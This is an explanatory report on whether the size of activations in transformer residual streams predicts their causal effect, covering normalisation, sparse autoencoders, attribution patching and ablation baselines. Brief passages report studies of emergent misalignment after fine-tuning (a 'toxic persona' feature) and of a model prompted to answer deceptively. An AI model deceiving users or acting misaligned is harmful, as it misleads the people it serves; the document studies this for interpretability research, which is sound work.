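# Whether activation magnitude indicates causal importance in transformer residual streams

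## The residual stream, the size of an activation and causal importance

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers for each token, and its layers change that vector only by adding to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the Llama and Qwen model families, a few of these numbers, at a few tokens, exceed the typical size by several orders of magnitude (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*).

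Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. A network has far more activations than researchers have time to examine, so a natural approach is to start with the largest. Experiments are needed to determine whether the largest parts of the residual stream also have the most influence on the model's predictions.

### A forward pass

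The Llama models are a convenient case, since Qwen and Mistral follow much of their design. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a lookup table supplies a starting vector, the embedding, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both kinds of block update the residual stream h by the same rule:

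h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard length, F is the block's own computation, and the block adds the result to the vector as it stood before. In Llama the rescaling is RMSNorm, which divides h by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates. The design has the name pre-norm because the rescaling comes before F. It affects only the copy that enters F, so the stored vector keeps its full length and can go on growing. (One very large component therefore shrinks all the others in the rescaled copy, which complicates the link between size and effect.)

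An attention block runs several heads in parallel. Each head scores the current token against itself and every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. An MLP in its simplest form multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width.

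Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

After the last block, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives a score, the logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Apart from the normalisation, the step from final vector to logits is linear, so the logits also split into a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the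 embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A component's term in that sum is its direct effect. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later blocks, so the two can differ.

### Coordinates, directions and features

A "component" here is any part of the computation that a researcher can intervene on, such as a layer's output, a head, a neuron, or something smaller within the residual stream. The smallest is a coordinate, which is one entry of the residual stream vector h. A direction is more general and can be any vector v of length one in the same space. The dot product of v and h gives the amount of h that lies along v. A coordinate is the special case in which v has a single nonzero entry.

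The basic architecture doesn't favour any particular set of coordinates for the residual stream, a property described as having no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. The neurons inside an MLP do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Trained models fit this description of the residual stream imperfectly, since the stream's most extreme values keep appearing in the same few coordinates.

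A feature is a direction (or sometimes a more complicated shape) that corresponds to a concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept and that the feature be causally relevant to how the concept shows up in behaviour. Much experimental work uses the word for any direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned, and leaves open whether that direction affects behaviour. This looser definition suits the present subject because it doesn't assume the causal effect in question.

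A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the standard form. An encoder computes a list of feature activations, a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ leaves no entry negative and sets most of them to zero. A decoder rebuilds the vector as W_dec a + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction dᵢ, so if fᵢ is the i-th entry of a, feature i contributes fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. In the classic version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features off most of the time. The list of features is much longer than x, and the reconstruction is never quite exact.

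### Four quantities called magnitude

Researchers use "magnitude" for at least four different quantities, and a claim that holds for one can fail for another.

The size of an activation can mean the value of a single coordinate at a single token. Sun and colleagues study extreme values of this kind.

A feature's activation is the number fᵢ that the SAE's encoder assigns to it. Its scale depends on how the SAE was trained, so an activation of 400 means little by itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that the selected features in Gemma-3-12B had a mean activation of 416.5 on text without reasoning but a median of only 26.2, so a minority of very strong activations accounted for most of the average.

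The contribution norm is the length of the vector that a component adds to the stream. For an SAE feature, it is the activation fᵢ times the length of dᵢ. Most SAE designs fix the length of dᵢ at one, so the contribution norm usually equals the activation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divide the norm of what a whole layer adds by the norm of the residual stream it adds to. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, this ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers.

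The last measure of size is the norm of the whole token vector, which tends to grow with depth as the additions accumulate. Over the range of layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), it grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A contribution of fixed length is therefore a smaller fraction of the stream late in the network than early.

A single large coordinate can account for most of a vector's norm. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, has a norm of 64. Changing one coordinate to 1,000 would raise the norm to about 1,002, and that coordinate would supply more than 99 per cent of the squared length, even though the other 4,095 values are unchanged.

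### Causal importance

To say that a component matters is to say what would happen if it were different. Barez and colleagues put this as a formula. Choose a prompt x and a measure M of the output, such as the probability of the right answer or the gap between two logits. Run the model normally. Then run it again with the component S replaced by some other value, and let everything downstream recompute. The intervention effect is

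s(S, x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

and its average over many prompts gives the component's causal importance for that behaviour. Researchers may also use the loss on ordinary text as the measure. Ferrando and colleagues write the replacement with the do-operator of causal inference, a notation that marks a value as set by the experimenter and distinguishes it from one that merely occurred.

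The most common intervention of this kind is ablation, in which the experimenter overwrites a component with a value that should not carry its usual information and measures how much the output changes. The replacement value is called the ablation baseline, and the distance from the actual value to the baseline is the displacement. The baseline can be, for example, zero or an average over other inputs. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ablate a set of SAE features by subtracting each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream and letting the forward pass continue.

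Importance in this sense differs from what one can observe or decode. A probe, usually a linear classifier, learns to predict some property from activations. A high score shows that the information is present but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model's prediction depends on it. Tiwari and colleagues tested this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a truth probe and a prompt that told the model to answer factual statements deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. Ablating features that appeared in both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features ranked highly only by the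 probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent.

In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that tokens can have either property without the other. A probe recovered the count accurately from some final-layer tokens, although swapping them no longer affected the prediction. Swapping some middle-layer tokens flipped the prediction, even though a probe recovered little from them.

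Tiwari and colleagues also found that the gradient ranking of features correlated only weakly with mean activation (r = 0.07). This doesn't show that size is unimportant, because a gradient measures effect per unit of activation, while the effect of removing a feature also depends on how active it is. The same experiments provide some evidence that size matters. When features were selected by both activation and alignment with the probe, 16 features flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, against 6.1 per cent for 16 features selected by alignment alone.

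### The case for starting with the largest

Barez and colleagues propose judging any importance score by how well it correlates with the intervention effect s(S, x). This report examines the assumption that activation magnitude is a good enough score by this standard. There are sensible reasons for making that assumption.

The best argument for linking magnitude to importance is based on how vectors add. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose L layers have each added an independent random vector of length one. The expected squared length of the total is L, so the next layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite it, or about 8 after 64 layers. A small contribution therefore changes the total vector very little, though it can still change a prediction if later computations are sensitive to its direction.

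Large features also account for most of an activation's variance. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the right person. At the final position, the largest SAE feature on each input explains 25 per cent of the activation's variance, the largest ten explain 84 per cent and the largest twenty 95 per cent. Yet the fifteen features that the paper identifies as carrying the names explain only about 31 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the largest features, because they are chosen afresh for every input while the fifteen stay fixed. Still, it shows the weakness of inferring causal importance from explained variance. Explained variance measures how well the features reconstruct the vector, and most of the vector may have nothing to do with the answer.

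Convenience is another reason to look at large activations. They are easy to find, and interpreters usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Changes in activation can also help narrow a search. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers investigated why fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice made it misbehave more widely. They ranked SAE features by how much their average activation had risen, then tested the top ones by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction while the model runs. Adding one feature, which they named "toxic persona", produced misaligned answers in the original model, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar first stage and gives tractability as a reason. Both procedures screen features by change in activation, not raw size,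 and then intervene to test their effects. This screening can miss a feature whose activation changes little but whose effect is large.

The remaining reason to use activation magnitude is that it takes less compute. One forward pass yields every activation, whereas ablating features one at a time takes another pass for each. Gradient-based estimates have mostly removed this advantage. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use one backward pass per prompt to estimate the effects of small interventions on all features, multiplying each proposed edit by the output's gradient. For single-feature ablations with a nonzero effect, these estimates had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

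Guo and colleagues give an example in which the smaller of two edits had the larger effect. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that a statistical discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked the example after seeing their results, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

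Whole layers are a less hand-picked example. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time, the late layers, which make small relative contributions, mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current token, but much less for predictions at later tokens. So whether size tracks importance can depend on which output one measures, even for the same component and intervention.

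### What depends on the answer

If activation magnitude is a poor guide to causal importance, researchers who only want to study a model waste time explaining large features that do little. This is less of a problem for monitoring, because a detector can work well on a feature that has no influence on behaviour, as long as the two remain correlated. However, the detector's success does not show that suppressing the feature would prevent the behaviour.

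Causal importance matters most in editing, because an edit is itself an intervention. Arad and colleagues distinguished features that mainly track patterns in the input from features that mainly change the output, and found that few features in Gemma-2 score highly on both measures. They amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much this promoted the tokens associated with it. Keeping only the features that did well on this test raised the average number of on-topic tokens per steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. On AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, the same filter raised the score at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.293 to 0.546, but at layer 31 only from 0.387 to 0.470. Their headline two- to threefold improvement is larger because it compares the filtered features with the benchmark's previously published SAE scores.

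Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage when they ablated sets of features. On held-out prompts, ablating sets selected by estimated effect changed the output more than ablating sets selected by correlation with the behaviour, in every combination of model and task they tried. The difference remained after they divided each effect by the length of the edit, so larger edits to the residual stream do not fully explain it.

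## How the size of a component turns into an effect on the output

Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the length of the edit to separate how far an intervention moves the residual stream from how strongly the output responds to each unit of movement. A first-order approximation makes the same separation for any component and shows where magnitude enters the calculation.

### Gradient times displacement

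Let a be a component's value in the normal run and a + δ the value that replaces it, so that the length of δ is the displacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect on an output measure M as Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), which is the intervention effect s(S, x) with its sign reversed. For a small enough δ,

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ = |∇M| |δ| cos θ

The gradient ∇M is how fast M changes with each entry of a, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the displacement. A replacement has a large effect if the value moves far, the later layers are sensitive at that point, and the movement lies along a direction they respond to. If any of these factors is close to zero, the estimated effect is too, unless another is very large.

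The magnitude of a enters the formula only through |δ|, the distance between a and its replacement. Zero ablation always moves a large component far, because |δ| then equals the magnitude of a. Other baselines, such as the component's average, can leave a large component almost unchanged.

Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 on every input, while another ranges from −3 to 3. If an experimenter replaces the first coordinate with its value on a different input, it stays at 1,000, so the output can't change. The same kind of replacement can move the second coordinate by as much as 6.

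Ranking components by size would reproduce the ranking by zero-ablation effect if |∇M| cos θ were about the same for all of them. Tiwari and colleagues' experiments suggest that it isn't, at least for SAE features, since the gradients they measured varied almost independently of mean activation. When a component makes up a large part of the stream, its size also changes how sensitive the model is to everything else at the same token.

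### What normalisation does to a large component

Since every block, like the final step to the logits, works from the normalised copy of the stream, any effect of a change in the stream has to pass through the normalisation. For a token's vector h with d coordinates, RMSNorm is

RMSNorm(h) = √d h / |h|

(Trained models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, but one can fold the gains into the next weight matrix.) The derivative of output i with respect to input j is −√d hᵢhⱼ/|h|³, plus √d/|h| when i and j are the same coordinate. With u = h/|h|, the unit vector along h, the full matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, is

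J = (√d / |h|)(I − uuᵀ)

*Transforming Rank* (2026) separates this matrix into a rescaling, √d/|h|, and a projection, I − uuᵀ, which removes the part of any displacement that lies along h. LayerNorm, the older method that GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same structure when applied to the mean-centred vector.

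The projection means that movement along h has no first-order effect on the normalised copy. The cancellation is exact for larger movements too, since doubling h doubles both the numerator and the denominator. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) states that RMSNorm removes any displacement purely along h, however long, provided that it doesn't reverse the vector's direction. A block can therefore add a very long vector along h and leave the next block's input unchanged. This does lengthen the stream, so whatever later blocks add will change its direction less.

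The factor 1/|h| is the reason why one very large component shrinks all the others in the normalised copy. Take the earlier vector of 4,096 coordinates, each 1 or −1, in which one value changes to 1,000. After normalisation the other 4,095 values fall from 1 to about 0.064 in absolute size, although nothing has happened to them in the stream. The large coordinate itself comes out at just under 64. It could not go higher, because Sun and colleagues prove that no normalised coordinate can exceed √d. (At tokens where a few coordinates dominate in this way, the normalised vector is nearly the same on every input, which is how extreme values come to support attention sinks, the tokens that attract attention whatever their meaning.)

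Removing a component usually shortens h and so enlarges the other components, which can make up for part of the loss.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) say that residual magnitude has little effect on the forward pass, because blocks respond far more to the direction of h than to its length. The gradient, however, should fall in proportion to 1/|h|. To test this, they removed one token's large coordinates one at a time and multiplied the gradient's norm by the token's root-mean-square size, |h|/√d. The product was 0.94 when they removed the largest coordinate and between 0.89 and 0.95 for the others. A nearly constant product agrees with the formula, but the range of sizes was narrow. Removing the largest coordinate changed the token's root-mean-square size by only about 5 per cent, no more than the scatter in the product. The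 experiment is better evidence that the token's total length matters, and that the largest coordinate is one of several contributors to it, than that the gradient scales exactly as 1/|h|.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 4, h = (100, 1, 0, 0), and the next layer reads only the second coordinate of the normalised vector. The length of h is just over 100, so the readout is about 2 × 1/100, or 0.02.

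| Intervention | New vector | Readout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 1, 0, 0) | 0.0200 | |
| Change the first coordinate to 101 | (101, 1, 0, 0) | 0.0198 | −0.0002 |
| Set the first coordinate to zero | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | +1.98 |
| Set the second coordinate to zero | (100, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.02 |

Nothing reads the first coordinate, yet setting it to zero multiplies the readout by 100. Measured by zero ablation, it is about 99 times as important as the second coordinate, which supplies the whole signal. If the first coordinate is always close to 100, a more typical replacement is 101. Using that baseline instead of zero reverses the ranking, because the readout then changes by only a hundredth as much as it does when the second coordinate is removed.

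The example also shows that a gradient can badly misestimate the effect of zeroing a component this large. At the original vector, the derivative of the readout with respect to the first coordinate is about −0.0002. This gives an almost perfect estimate of the effect of raising the coordinate from 100 to 101. But multiplying the derivative by −100 to estimate the effect of zeroing the coordinate gives a rise of 0.02, when the readout actually rises by 1.98.

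Nearly all of the 100 units of movement lie along h, and only about 1 unit lies at right angles to it. The Jacobian maps the part along h to zero and correctly gives a small response to the rest. The gap arises because the movement along h also removes almost the entire vector. What remains has a length of 0.01 in the old direction and 1 at right angles, so the vector has turned by more than 89 degrees. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* bounds the error after normalisation by the sideways movement divided by the length left along h, which is 100 here.

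A real model has thousands of coordinates and many readouts, so the size of the jump in this example isn't significant. But the example shows that zero-ablating a component can have a large effect even when the component carries no information, because the component may only have been reducing the scale of everything else.

### Why the same size counts for less in a late layer

If a component's influence depends on its size relative to |h|, that influence is affected by changes in |h| through the network. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) reported early measurements of this norm in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. In GPT2-XL it grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, but in some of EleutherAI's models the norm fell over part of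 the network.

Heimersheim and Turner traced much of the growth in norm to the weights. When they fed random vectors of fixed size into GPT2-XL's MLPs, later MLPs gave larger outputs, and over layers 30 to 43 the outputs grew at about the observed rate. Their favoured explanation was that a block receives only the normalised stream, so it lacks the scale information needed to cancel an old feature exactly. It is easier to write new features slightly larger so that they outweigh the old one. The models with shrinking norms were unexpected under this explanation, and they suggested that a model might learn to predict the scale in some cases. The first token is a plausible case, since it can't attend to anything else and its values hardly vary. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied are consistent with this suggestion, since they occur mostly at the first token and one or a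 few late blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

Later measurements confirm that the norm grows with depth, but the growth does not follow a single law. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, averaged the norm over the tokens of short stories in Gemma-2-27B. It rose from roughly 940 at layer 0 to 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer, with one large drop of about 4,100 shortly before the end. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the norm stays fairly stable for the first three-quarters of the layers and rises sharply in the last quarter.

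Suppose a head writes a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to the stream. Based on Hollowell's figures, this would turn a stream vector of average length by about 47 degrees at layer 0, 17 degrees at layer 12, about 3 degrees at layer 31 and 1.3 degrees at the last layer. Later blocks respond mainly to the direction of the stream, so the same vector would change their input far less if it were written in a late layer.

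Early contributions don't always have more effect on the answer. If two vectors of equal length and the same direction survive to the end of the stream, they have the same direct effect on the logits, whichever layers wrote them, because the final normalisation divides both by the same |h|. But more blocks have received the earlier vector, some of them while the stream was still short, which can give it more indirect effect. This is consistent with the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues, in which late layers mattered for the current prediction but had little influence on other layers' computations.

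Layers partly compensate by writing longer vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks grow with depth, but more slowly than the stream. They suggest that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages full compensation. Relative contributions shrink less with depth in the Qwen 3 models, particularly the 14-billion-parameter one, so the amount of dilution varies between models.

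They also measured the direction of each layer's contribution, which its norm doesn't capture. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, contributions tend to point partly along the residual stream h. That part lengthens h without turning it, so the contribution's norm overstates how much the layer changes the next layer's normalized input. Through most of the first half, contributions tend to point partly against the stream, removing some of what is already there.

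Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, add that compensation can only work on average. Two token vectors that differ only in length become identical after normalisation, so a block adds the same update to both. That update may substantially change the direction of the shorter vector but barely affect the longer one. Their alternative architecture scales each update to the current length of the stream and removes the part that lies along it. In their comparison, standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than the alternative, which trained to a lower loss, with the biggest gains in the deepest networks. This suggests that dilution hurts performance, although the new design changes several things at once.

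A disturbance can fade because later layers counteract it, as well as because it is diluted. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and compared the disturbed stream with the normal one, layer by layer. The angle between the two shrank, which dilution alone could explain. But the absolute difference along the injected direction also decayed roughly exponentially, so later layers must have been adding components that opposed it. Neither the size of a component when a block writes it nor its share of the stream at that moment is enough to predict how much of it will reach the output.

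### Where the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching is the first-order formula used in practice. It approximates activation patching, which copies a component's value from a run on one prompt into a run on a contrasting prompt and recomputes the output. Attribution patching skips the recomputation and estimates the change in output as gradient times displacement. Comparing the two results shows how accurate the formula is.

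The estimates often agree poorly with the exact effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an early test in which the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from its normal value to the replacement, the effect rose quickly and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope overshot it.

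Zhang and Wang express the error as

Δ − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M and measures how the gradient itself changes. The quadratic term grows with the square of the displacement and the remainder at most with its cube. All else equal, then, the estimate gets worse as the replacement moves further from the original value, and under zero ablation the largest components move furthest.

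Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature arises in the network downstream of the component, rather than in the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Their own correction, which uses the full network's curvature at several points along the path, cut the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

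The worked example makes normalisation an obvious possible source of the downstream curvature, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this directly in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching of the residual stream before each block was no more accurate in a model retrained to work without LayerNorm than in an ordinary one. So either normalisation isn't the main source of error for patches of this kind, or other nonlinearities take its place when it is removed.

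The worked example differs from most patches because its displacement is as long as the vector. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) shows that the Jacobian approximates RMSNorm's response with an error of order √d |δ|²/|h|². For a sideways displacement, the error is about |δ|/|h| relative to the first-order effect. The error from normalisation is therefore on the order of 1 per cent for a head whose change amounts to 1 per cent of the stream, but it becomes serious for a coordinate that supplies most of the norm. *AtP* (2024) makes a similar distinction for LayerNorm. Almost all the components it considers move the stream only slightly, and treating the norm as a constant would generally not help with them. It should help with patches to the whole stream, which can point in a very different direction while keeping a similar length.

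The errors can also be very uneven across components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports a GPT-2 experiment in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. A few exact interventions could therefore correct most of a ranking, if one knows where to make them.

### Stable regions

The linear estimate is too large when the output levels off, and it can be far too small when the output hardly responds at first and then changes suddenly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports this sudden change in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, following an earlier observation in GPT-2.

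They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream vector at the last token after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then reran the first prompt, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the final layer's output moved from its original value, as a fraction of the distance it moves when B replaces A completely. If the output moved in proportion to the displacement, a graph of this fraction against α would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

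For two prompts that differed only in ending "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the graph in Qwen2-0.5B was close to a straight line. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the graph was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in a similar way. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

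They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. In Qwen2-0.5B, the maximum slope was below 1.2 for some pairs and above 10 for others. At a slope of 10, a tenth of the path is enough to produce the entire change in output.

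These jumps don't correspond to single neurons switching on or off. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (the values that control how much each MLP neuron passes on) changed sign, while the output typically crossed one boundary.

The data from Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions at this layer group prompts by their last token. The pairs with low slopes consistently shared a last token, such as "the" or "and", even when the rest of the text had nothing in common, while the pairs with high slopes had different last tokens. After one layer, the vector at the last position may still encode little more than the token itself. Janiak and colleagues interpret the regions more broadly, as groups of prompts with similar meanings.

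A gradient near zero may only mean that the stream is in the middle of a flat region, and moving it further in the same direction could still have a large effect. The linear formula can therefore miss the effect of a component's size, because removing the component may push the stream over a boundary only if the component is large enough. Two components could each appear unimportant when ablated alone but still change the answer when ablated together.

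The experiments don't show how often this happens in ablation. They moved the whole vector between two values that real prompts produce, whereas setting one large component to zero can create a vector that no prompt would produce. Most of them also intervened after the first layer. In Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother when the intervention came after layer 7, although a clear jump remained. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, the family in which Tiwari, Arad, Guo and their colleagues measured the effects of SAE features.

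## What zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation and patching measure

In the worked example, replacing the same coordinate with zero or with a typical value led to opposite conclusions about its importance. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to replace that output with some other value.

### The procedures

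Every ablation compares a normal run with a second run on the same input, in which the experimenter overwrites a component's value and recomputes everything downstream. The methods differ in the replacement value and in what the experimenter must record to obtain it. Activation patching works the same way but takes the replacement value from a run on a second prompt.

| Method | What the experimenter records beforehand | What replaces the component's value | What the effect tests |
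|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Nothing | Zero | Whether the model needs the value at all |
| Mean ablation | The component's values on a reference set of inputs | Their average | Whether the model needs the way the value varies |
| Resample ablation | The component's value on a randomly drawn input | That value | Whether the model needs the value to match the current input |
| Optimal ablation | The model's loss under a series of trial constants | The constant with the lowest loss | How well the model can do without information from the component |
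| Activation patching | The component's value on a chosen contrasting prompt | That value | Whether the model needs the difference between the two prompts |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an attention head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the deviation with one from another input.

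Mean or resample ablation has no effect on a head that adds the same vector on every input, however much the model relies on that vector. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda for an argument against zero ablation. If a head always adds 100 to the residual stream, zeroing it could wreck the model even though the head's output carries no information about the input. In the paper's experiment, mean-ablating the first-layer heads of a small transformer that continues number sequences raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that the heads' outputs depend little on their inputs and that the heads are comparatively less useful. The experiment supports the first conclusion, but it can't show that the heads are less useful, because mean ablation left their constant contribution in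 place.

Researchers also choose whether to let everything downstream of an ablation recompute. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes full ablation, which does, and a variant that saves all attention patterns in a first run and forces the second run to reuse them. The variant excludes any effect a head has on where later heads attend. It could therefore make a component look unimportant if the component matters mainly through that effect, as extreme values at the first token may.

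### Activation patching

Patching takes three runs. In the example that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component set to its saved clean value. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the usual score is

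(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and a score of 1 means it restored all of it. A sweep repeats the third run for every component of interest.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish denoising, which copies a clean value into the corrupted run, from noising, which copies a corrupted value into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Noising resembles resample ablation, except that the experimenter chooses the source prompt.

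Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean value already reflects everything that came before it. If two heads could each supply the answer alone, denoising either one would restore it, while noising just one would do nothing because the other would still be intact.

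If denoising a component leaves the output unchanged, the component may still carry relevant information, as the head does in the Nobel example. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, instead makes the common inference that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

The choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language of the text. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden won't find components that represent only that the sentence is about a political leader, because their values hardly differ between the prompts. For the same reason, patching can't detect a large coordinate that has the same value on both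 prompts.

### How far each baseline moves a component

The expected displacement under each baseline follows from the component's mean and variance. Let a be the component's value on a random input, m its mean, and V its total variance, E|a − m|². Then a = m + e, where e averages to zero.

Zero ablation moves the component by |a|, and

E|a|² = |m|² + 2m·E[e] + E|e|² = |m|² + V

Mean ablation moves it from m + e to m, so the expected squared displacement is E|e|² = V. Resample ablation replaces m + e with m + e′, where e′ comes from an independent input. The mean cancels, which leaves

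E|e′ − e|² = E|e′|² − 2E[e′·e] + E|e|² = 2V

The middle term vanishes because e′ and e are independent and both average to zero. For any other constant c, the result is |m − c|² + V, so the mean is the constant that moves the component least. Zero ablation sets c = 0, which adds |m|² to the result.

Suppose the output changes by one unit for every one-unit change in either of two components, A and B. Component A has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, while component B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

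| Baseline | Mean squared displacement of A | Mean squared displacement of B | More important component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10,001 | 25 | A |
| Mean | 1 | 25 | B |
| Resample | 2 | 50 | B |

Zero ablation typically changes A by about 100 units and B by 5. Mean ablation changes A by 1 and B still by 5. The two would rank equally under zero ablation if the output were 20 times as sensitive to B as to A, and under mean ablation if it were five times as sensitive to A as to B.

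Both rankings are valid. If the rest of the model depends on A's steady contribution of 100, A matters a great deal, and zero ablation detects this. B matters more when the aim is to find the components that distinguish one input from another.

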